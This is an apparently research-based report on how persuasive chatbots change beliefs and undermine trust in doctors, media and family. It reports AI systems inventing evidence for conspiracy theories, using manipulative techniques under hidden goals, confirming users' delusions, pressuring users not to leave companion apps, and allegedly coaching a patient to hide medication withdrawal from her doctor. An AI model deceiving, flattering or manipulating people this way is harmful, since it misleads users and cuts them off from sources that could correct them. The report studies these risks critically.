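| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told people that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Its claim therefore had little effect without evidence. The other changes may also have made some difference, because the experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

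In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, participants' confidence in their theory fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message written for the individual participant lowered it by 11.8 points. Among people who started above 50, 23% finished below 50 after the standard conversation. Most still thought their theory was more likely true than false, but an accurate answer to their own reasons had greatly reduced their confidence in a few minutes.

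Trust in AI made some difference. Costello and colleagues combined this experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale. For each extra point of trust, confidence fell about 2 points more. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, confidence still fell 10.7 points more than in a control group.

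That is good evidence that people don't simply defer to a machine. In another experiment, which Costello and colleagues cite, participants who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. But general wariness of new technology is much milder than the belief that someone has rigged this particular chatbot. Nobody in these experiments told participants beforehand that the AI's maker was part of the plot, as a speaker protecting a conspiracy theory might. Some participants who weren't persuaded complained that the AI seemed biased or untrustworthy.

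People also still have to take the AI's facts on trust. When it tells someone how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became, she probably can't check the figure during the conversation. She can judge other arguments for herself, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over fifty years. Costello and colleagues didn't test facts and arguments separately, because the instruction to avoid evidence removed both.

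An AI has fewer facts to offer about a recent event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran an experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. All 472 participants held some conspiratorial view of the attack. Those who discussed it with the AI finished about 7 points less confident in their theory than those who discussed something unrelated, and nearly 6 points less confident than those who read a list of the known facts.

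The AI had so little evidence to cite that it spent less of the conversation on facts and reasoning than it did with older theories, and more on how much was still unknown. The conversation didn't detectably increase trust in the official explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because no clear official explanation existed yet. People can also give up a theory about a shooting without deciding that the authorities are reliable, and the evidence that week may have supported neither the theory nor trust in the authorities.

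They repeated the experiment with 1,042 people after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, and confidence again fell by about 7 points. This time trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, but the increase was not significant compared with the list of facts.

The evidence that these conversations change how people judge later events is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a second gunman at one of his properties. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were less likely to say that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on participants' beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later, though those participants scored about 3 points lower on general belief in conspiracy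 theories.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand first reported the effect of such conversations in *Science* in 2024, when many researchers thought that evidence could do little to change committed believers' minds. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. This effect lasted much longer than that of watching CNN, perhaps because the AI answered each person's own reasons for believing, or because few people hear their theory repeated as often as Fox viewers hear the network's claims.

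### Whether trust has to come first

Nguyen argues that new information can free someone from a bubble but usually not from an echo chamber. A member of an echo chamber needs someone to repair her trust in outsiders before their evidence can persuade her. He describes a drastic remedy modelled on Descartes, a "social epistemic reboot", in which she sets aside everything she believes about whom to trust and gives each source the same initial trust, regardless of side. He doesn't expect many people to do this unprompted, and thinks they are likely to need an outsider they have come to trust.

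His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading family of the American white nationalist movement and became one of its rising figures. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust people whom the movement treated as enemies, and after a few years publicly rejected its ideas. Arguments mattered too. In the journalist Eli Saslow's account, another student spent many months going through research on race with Black. It is hard to know whether either the dinners or the research would have had any effect alone.

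The experiments count against a strict reading of Nguyen's argument. Fox viewers learned from CNN while their opinion of it stayed the same, and people with little trust in AI changed their minds after talking to one. Neither group had to befriend an outsider first. But the participants' willingness to take surveys for money suggests they were already somewhat open, and few of them can have been as isolated as Black was. Nguyen could also point out that the Fox viewers stopped watching CNN when the payments ended, because they had no more reason to trust it than before.

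On balance, evidence can often change a particular belief even when people still distrust the source. Trust matters more for whether they keep consulting that source on other questions. A listener who has learned from a test kit that her water contains no lead may still ignore the discredited laboratory when it warns of a real leak.

Contact with a source sometimes improves people's opinion of it. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) reports that American partisans dislike news outlets they rarely see, partly because they hold inaccurate stereotypes of them. In its survey experiments, showing people nonpolitical material from those outlets made them less hostile. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) describes a test in which people used an online news site for a week. Seeing more from the other side's outlets made Democrats less convinced that Fox News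 was unfair, but it didn't change Republicans' view of the liberal channel MSNBC. These mixed results and the Fox viewers' unchanged opinion of CNN suggest that exposure alone doesn't reliably rebuild trust.

The evidence that can reasonably restore a listener's trust depends on the original charge. Suppose the host had called the laboratory careless, and the listener suspects it of tossing a coin. She could send it garden soil whose contents she already knows. A good laboratory would be right with probability 0.9 and a coin-tossing one with probability 0.5, so six correct answers in a row would raise her trust from 0.20 to 0.89. If the host had instead said that the water company pays the laboratory for false verdicts, correct soil tests should leave her trust unchanged, because a bribed laboratory would have no reason to lie about soil.

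She needs a test that a bribed laboratory would fail. The town's chemistry teacher could add a harmful chemical to one bottle of tap water, mix it with ordinary bottles from residents' kitchens, and send them all to the laboratory with identical labels. A laboratory bribed to call the town's water safe regardless of its findings would call every bottle safe. If the laboratory identifies the contaminated bottle, she has strong evidence that it is honest, and its "safe" verdict on even one of the others should lower her estimate from 0.70 to about 0.21. Only the teacher would know which bottle was contaminated, which would answer any claim by the host that someone tipped off the laboratory.

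## Experiments with chatbots instructed to persuade

A chatbot can answer a listener's objections as she raises them, whereas the radio host has to guess them and answer them in advance. If she types that her own doctor drinks the tap water, the chatbot's reply can address the doctor, and if she then mentions the university's chemists, its next reply can address them. Its argument therefore grows during the conversation to cover the objections that matter to her.

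This makes attacks on sources less necessary but easier to target. The host attacks the laboratory partly because he can't prepare an answer to each of its points, whereas a chatbot can write one in seconds. The host also has to accuse every institution that any of his listeners might believe. If there are five, and each accusation independently has an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 32. If a chatbot learns that a listener would believe only the university, it can accuse the university alone, and she only has to accept a claim with a 1 in 2 chance of being true.

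Conversation persuades people more than a fixed text, but it is less clear that answering objections is the reason. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Chatbots built on 19 large language models tried to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale than a 200-word message from the same model, making the conversation 41% more persuasive. With the larger GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.6 points, or 52%.

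The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more material than the short message, so the extra material may explain the gain. Giving the model information about the participant beforehand, such as the reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points. In the earlier research on talking people out of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues also found that a single message tailored to the participant did nearly as well as a conversation.

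### Many claims, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots one of eight instructions at random. These included offering plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and drawing out the participant's views before arguing. The instruction to use facts worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and drawing out views first both did worse than the plain instruction. Across all eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

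None of the eight instructions, as the researchers describe them, was to discredit people who disagree. One was to argue in the style of a parliamentary debate, which may have led the model to make some attacks of this kind. An accusation such as "the water company pays the laboratory" is also a checkable claim, so it would have counted towards the total, like statistics and dates.

The researchers had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But the more persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The combinations of model, training and instruction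 that persuaded people most changed opinions by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

The chatbots' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones and make false ones instead.

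Training for persuasion could also lead a chatbot to attack sources without anyone intending it. In one method, a second model was trained on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. The same process would select replies that accuse a laboratory of corruption if such accusations change minds.

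### AI against expert persuaders

Skilled people also choose their facts and answer objections as they arise. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared skilled human persuaders with leading AI models in text conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The people with the best chance of out-persuading the AI were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the political issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a £1,000 prize.

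| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them. The AI also raised more money than canvassers who had fundraised for Save the Children. Conversations with the canvassers increased people's donations from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, and conversations with the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

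The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who misses a false statistic among 37 claims may also miss a false accusation against a laboratory, though the researchers didn't examine accusations separately.

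Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Distrust of a source might last longer than an opinion about a policy, because later reports can reinforce the distrust. In the earlier calculation, a listener who had lost faith in the laboratory trusted it even less after it called the water safe. Nobody has measured whether this happens after a conversation with a chatbot.

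The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts. The host's regular listeners have known him for years, so a chatbot that can beat a champion debater might still persuade them less than he does.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Earlier experiments showed that an AI can argue people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it can also argue people into them.

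In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot received this description as the first message and was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

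One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, an AI explained that the trails behind aircraft are condensation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. Most people's opinions moved much less.

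The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed by the research organisation FAR.AI. Average belief started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the true side had no clear advantage on average. However, the true side produced more large changes. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Belief in theories that the conversation hadn't covered also shifted in the direction the AI had argued.

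Participants' trust in AI rose more after the AI had argued for the conspiracy theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after it had argued against it (0.37 points). They also thought the AI that argued for the theory made stronger arguments, gave them more new information, and was less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants already half believed their theories, so an AI that argued against the theories was challenging their judgment.

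The difference in trust is small, however, and in the second experiment it was not quite statistically significant. The article's pooled analysis of all four experiments found the opposite, with more trust and better ratings for the AI that argued *against* the theory. That analysis excluded conversations in which the AI didn't argue as instructed, but this doesn't obviously explain the reversal. The finding about trust is therefore less secure than the findings about belief.

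The true side had a much larger effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When three of the four models argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fourth model mostly refused to argue for the theories. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe. This would slow the spread of a false theory, but it would also give friends fewer chances to contradict someone who has come to believe it.

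### How much the correction shows

Everyone who had talked to an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory received a correction straight afterwards. They first read a statement that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. A second AI, given the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level.

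The written statement was also an attack on a source, but a justified one. The researchers knew what they had told the AI to do, so participants had excellent reason to believe them. By undercutting the AI's arguments, the statement alone should have returned people's belief in the theory to roughly where it began. Belief ended lower than that, so the rebuttals probably had an effect too. Participants may also have concluded that a theory with real evidence wouldn't need invented evidence, or they may have tried to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because everyone received both the statement and the rebuttals.

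In the fourth experiment, people whom the first AI had talked out of a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. The correction therefore did not simply make people reject whatever the first AI had argued.

A listener who has been using a deceptive chatbot at home is in a much worse position. Nobody tells her that it has misled her. The correction may arrive weeks later in a newspaper that the chatbot has already described as corrupt, and she can go back and ask the chatbot about it. In the experiments, the first AI was no longer in the conversation when the correction arrived, and its task had been to argue about the theory, not to prepare people for a correction. In the earlier town example, discrediting the laboratory removed most of the effect of its "safe" report. The experiments don't rule out a loss that large, because they tested an immediate correction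 from a source that nobody had attacked.

### Evidence about attacks on sources

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to attack rival sources in some conversations but not in others, with everything else kept the same. In their main article, Costello and colleagues don't report how often the AI attacked experts or the news media, but they have put conversations online, so other researchers could count such attacks. Other researchers can't do this for the contest with the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, doesn't allow them to share the rest, partly because others could use transcripts labeled with their results to train more persuasive models.

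The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model about public policy, investments or health supplements, and others read short arguments on cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They also told it to use manipulative techniques in one version and not to deceive people in the other.

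An AI judge then searched the conversations about public policy for eight techniques. One was "othering and maligning", which presumably includes speaking ill of people who disagree. Another was making people doubt their environment. The model used at least one of the eight in 30% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 9% when it was not. Othering and maligning was among the three most common in both cases.

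Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned others or cast doubt on their environment, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. This is weak evidence that attacks on sources work. The researchers didn't assign the techniques individually, so the model may have maligned opponents more often when participants already seemed receptive. They also tested many combinations of techniques and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. The category for maligning others is also broad enough that it may include insults to people who aren't sources.

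The randomized comparison gives a less alarming result. On public policy, the model told to manipulate changed no more minds than the one told not to deceive, despite using the techniques more than three times as often. The effective and counterproductive techniques may have cancelled each other out, or the techniques may have made little difference.

Researchers could adapt the four-group experiment described earlier for the town. The chatbot would give everyone the same arguments but tell half the participants that a particular newspaper is dishonest. A week later, people in each half would read a correction, some from that newspaper and some from one the chatbot hadn't mentioned.

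Mild distrust of a chatbot seems to do little to limit its influence. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. The researchers told some participants that it was American and others that it was Chinese, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the debate, those told it was Chinese had less confidence in its good intentions, but no less in its competence. They changed their minds about as much as the others did. These were questions of opinion, on which people can weigh an argument without trusting whoever makes it.

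### Accurate claims and misleading attacks

Costello and colleagues tested safeguards in their second, third and fourth experiments. OpenAI's built-in safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o agreed to argue for the conspiracy theory 97% of the time. In the third experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theory. The fourth, with 1,272 participants, used the standard versions of four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers every model except GPT-5.2.

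| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
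| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Instructing the AI to be accurate greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI was told to support the theory but failed to. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as the standard model's.

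OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved this way without any instruction to be accurate. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and openly refused in 16%. Average belief therefore fell by 14.0 points. Only 4% of its claims were false. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote such theories, but the other three developers' models complied at least 88% of the time.

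The accurate arguments still raised belief because true statements can mislead. Choosing them in order to mislead is known as "paltering". Suppose a chatbot tells the host's listener that the water company pays the laboratory, that inspectors once fined the laboratory for late paperwork, and that its last forty tests for the company all came back "safe". If all of this is true, a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would pass them all. But the chatbot could have left out that the law requires the company to pay for testing, and that a university repeats a sample of the tests every year and has always got the same results.

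Such an omission can have a large effect. Suppose there are twenty things to check about a laboratory, and an honest laboratory looks bad on one in six of them, while a paid one looks bad on one in three. The town's laboratory looks bad on three of the twenty, about what we would expect if it is honest. A listener who starts with a trust of 0.90 and sees all twenty facts should raise her trust to 0.98. If the chatbot tells her only the three bad ones, and she assumes they were selected at random, her trust falls to 0.53.

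She would be much harder to mislead if she knew how the chatbot had chosen its facts. A chatbot that searches all twenty for bad ones would find at least three at two out of three honest laboratories, so finding that many is weak evidence of corruption. Once she allows for this, her trust should fall only to 0.86. But she has to realise that the chatbot is an advocate, and it may not seem like one if it calmly answers all her questions.

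Many attacks on sources also contain little that a fact-checker can test. "You can't expect a laboratory to bite the hand that feeds it," for example, is an inference about motives. Costello and colleagues counted only specific, verifiable claims when they measured accuracy, and left out inferences and general remarks about what people can know. A chatbot could therefore score well on accuracy even if most of the harm it did came from insinuation.

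The three damaging facts about the laboratory would also belong in an honest warning. A chatbot that told the listener who pays for the tests, and then about the university's checks, would help her judge the laboratory's report. A rule against criticising sources would prevent such a warning.

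## Chatbots that displace other sources, and possible safeguards

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots what to argue. A commercial chatbot may have no such instruction and still leave people relying less on their doctor, newspaper or family. Its operator may have instructed it to treat certain sources as unreliable. It may agree with suspicions its users already hold, or users may spend so much time with it that they stop turning to anyone else.

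Relying less on a source isn't always a loss. Someone who asks a chatbot how to unblock a sink instead of ringing her brother has probably lost nothing, and if he gives terrible advice about money, she may be better off relying on him less for that. She is harmed when she stops learning from someone who would have corrected her.

### Instructions from the company

In early July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In an update two months earlier, xAI had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

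The instruction looks less one-sided in context. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the prompt, applies the same assumption to users of X, Musk's social network, and tells Grok to look for sources that represent all parties to a controversy. Opinion columns are usually biased, and it helps readers to remember that, but the sentence doesn't mention the opinions of companies, governments or xAI's owner. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, would search for what xAI or Musk had said and align its answer with that. xAI called this a problem and changed the prompt to reduce it.

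The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that on 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok's answers had been moving to the political right, and the shift then sped up. Its answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July. xAI went back to an earlier prompt on 15 July. A company can evidently change a chatbot's answers within days, but xAI changed several instructions at once, so the sentence about the media may have contributed little to the shift. None of these reports measured whether Grok's users came to trust newspapers less.

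Grok's website exposed a blunter instruction in the prompts for its characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a prompt instructing one character to convince users that conspiracy theories are true, such as the claim that a secret global cabal controls the world. People may have talked to that character for fun, and the prompt doesn't show how many believed it.

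An instruction of this kind can work without the user hearing any accusation. Suppose the radio host's listener asks a chatbot to take the laboratory's "safe" report into account. With the earlier figures, a chatbot that treats the laboratory as trustworthy should put the chance of contamination at 0.33, while one whose operator has told it to assume that laboratories are usually bought will put it at 0.66. The listener can ask the host why he distrusts the laboratory, because he tells her that he does, but the chatbot may give her only its estimate without mentioning the assumption behind it.

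Outsiders could find such a rule if companies published their chatbots' instructions in full. xAI keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts, but when Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that Willison couldn't find in the published history. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts for its chat products.

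### Agreeing with what users already suspect

Chatbots can learn to agree with users too readily without anyone instructing them to, because developers have long trained them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. The best evidence of what this does in ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves.

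About one in 1,300 of the conversations studied (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such cases. Claude made things up less often than it agreed with users' false beliefs. In one group of conversations, users said that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were spying on them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof. Users then built theories in which every new event confirmed the plot.

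Relatives and colleagues are also the people most likely to talk someone out of such a theory. The chatbot discredits them when it confirms that they are part of the plot. The radio host has to get his listeners to accept a charge they hadn't thought of, but the chatbot's user has already made the accusation and only wants a second opinion.

She should give that opinion very little weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her brother is reading her messages. If the chatbot were right nine times in ten, its agreement would raise this to 79%. But if it agrees with 95% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 34%. If she keeps asking and treats three confirmations as independent opinions from an adviser who is right nine times in ten, she will reach 99.7%.

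Sharma and colleagues also describe people who consulted Claude about almost every decision. Some dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, and others avoided them even though Claude had recommended them. Among users who showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter had no working support from other people. These users may have lost that support because of Claude, or turned to Claude because they had already lost it. The researchers looked at single conversations and didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't tell which.

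Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training on those ratings alone could therefore reward a chatbot for misleading people. But the researchers also tested a preference model, a program the company uses to score answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into such behaviour. Picking the answers it scored highest did not make harmful answers much more or less common.

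People can notice flattery but may miss subtler agreement. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. Participants trusted the chatbot less when it praised them and also shifted toward their opinion, but more when it shifted toward their opinion in a neutral tone. The experiment didn't measure whether they trusted anyone else less, so it doesn't show whether agreeable chatbots displace other sources.

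### Companions that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain from keeping their audience, as the talk-radio host does. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving.

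In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep users from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a company can build a companion app without this tactic.

They then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot and were free to leave.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Further messages sent |
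|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| It asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and many out of politeness, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

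This is good evidence that companion chatbots pressure users, but not that they isolate them. The longest average delay was about a minute and a half, and none of the tactics involved criticising the user's friends. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which companion chatbots made people less lonely. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute points to a slower process, in which users feel responsible for a companion that seems to need their care. In the Claude conversations, some users called the chatbot the only one who understood them, but those were the users' words. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to a companion for several months and measured how often they confided in anyone else.

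### What the lawsuits allege

Several families say that a chatbot isolated someone. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their teenage son's suicide, allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made users dependent on it and, in two cases, led them into psychosis. The lawyers expect the suits to join a coordinated group of cases in San Francisco. The press release gives only the plaintiffs' side, and no court has yet tested the claims in the new suits.

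The complaint most relevant to this report involves Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that ChatGPT planned a 25-day withdrawal from her seizure medicine, told her not to mention it at a medical appointment, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn. The company had not yet responded in court.

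If the allegation is true, the chatbot removed a rival source without attacking it. A doctor who doesn't know that his patient is cutting her dose can't object, and she may take his silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. She would trust him as much as before but learn nothing from him about whether to cut the dose.

Even so, the chatbot may not have caused her isolation. A Romanian account of the complaint, *Familia unei femei care a murit după o criză de epilepsie*, reports that fear of a seizure in public had made her withdraw from other people, and that she began using ChatGPT often during that time. Someone who is already isolated has fewer people to check a chatbot's advice with, so bad advice could do more harm even if the chatbot didn't cause the isolation.

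### Whether persuasive AI is a reason to distrust arguments

A chatbot might also weaken other sources without mentioning them, by making convincing arguments too common. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people but may not become reliably truthful. People who meet many such arguments would then have less reason to trust any belief they formed by being convinced, including those they got from honest people.

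Suppose a listener finds 60% of arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 20% of arguments for false ones. Being convinced then favours the conclusion by 3 to 1, enough to raise her credence from 0.50 to 0.75. Now suppose half the arguments she meets come from an AI that convinces her 95% of the time whether or not the conclusion is true, and she can't tell which half. An argument for a true conclusion now convinces her 77.5% of the time, and one for a false conclusion 57.5%. The ratio falls to 1.35 to 1, so being convinced should raise her credence only to 0.57, even when the argument comes from an honest scientist.

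The conclusion follows if the figures are right, but they may be wrong. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, false claims lost much of their persuasive power when the AI had to be accurate, so an AI with that requirement would still convince people of true conclusions more easily than of false ones. Listeners can also check the logic of some arguments themselves, though usually not the facts.

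The usual ways of deciding whom to believe work badly with chatbots. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) points out that people who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. He adds that a chatbot can't have authority because it has only a model of language and none of the world. His point about style holds without this stronger claim. Readers can check a chatbot that searches the web and links to what it found, whether or not it has a model of the world.

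McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks that some of the worry about persuasive AI is overblown and that the main danger is a few powerful actors dominating the supply of arguments. He assumes that AI is about as persuasive as people. Its victories over champion debaters have since called that into question, but his main point still holds. If ten convincing arguments all come from one company's model, they are like results from ten laboratories with the same funder, and their agreement adds much less support than it seems to.

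People may trust chatbots too much. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people tricky questions about physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss five with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and always argued for the wrong answer with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation later followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the misleading one 21%. Those who didn't see the answers did not learn which chatbot to trust, and followed the misleading one 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

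According to the philosophical argument, people ought to have a certain doubt in some circumstances, but Jones and colleagues found that many don't have it. An outside source that supplied the right answers helped, but nobody in the experiment had attacked that source. A chatbot that persuades someone to distrust her doctor, or to skip a blood test, could remove the feedback she needs to find out that the chatbot is wrong. The philosophical argument is also a reason to worry more about attacks on sources, because people who can no longer judge by how convincing an argument is must rely more on the track record of whoever makes it.

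### Rules for judging sources

A developer can act at several points, starting with how the model weighs a source before it answers. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that developers should write down and publish the rules for this weighing. In a preregistered study, Loi asked AI models to rate the same political arguments under different organisations' names. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security 0.64 out of 1 under the name of the College Republicans and 0.36 under that of CODEPINK, an anti-war group. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.72 under the first name and 0.74 under the second. The penalty therefore depended on the combination of name and argument, not on the name alone.

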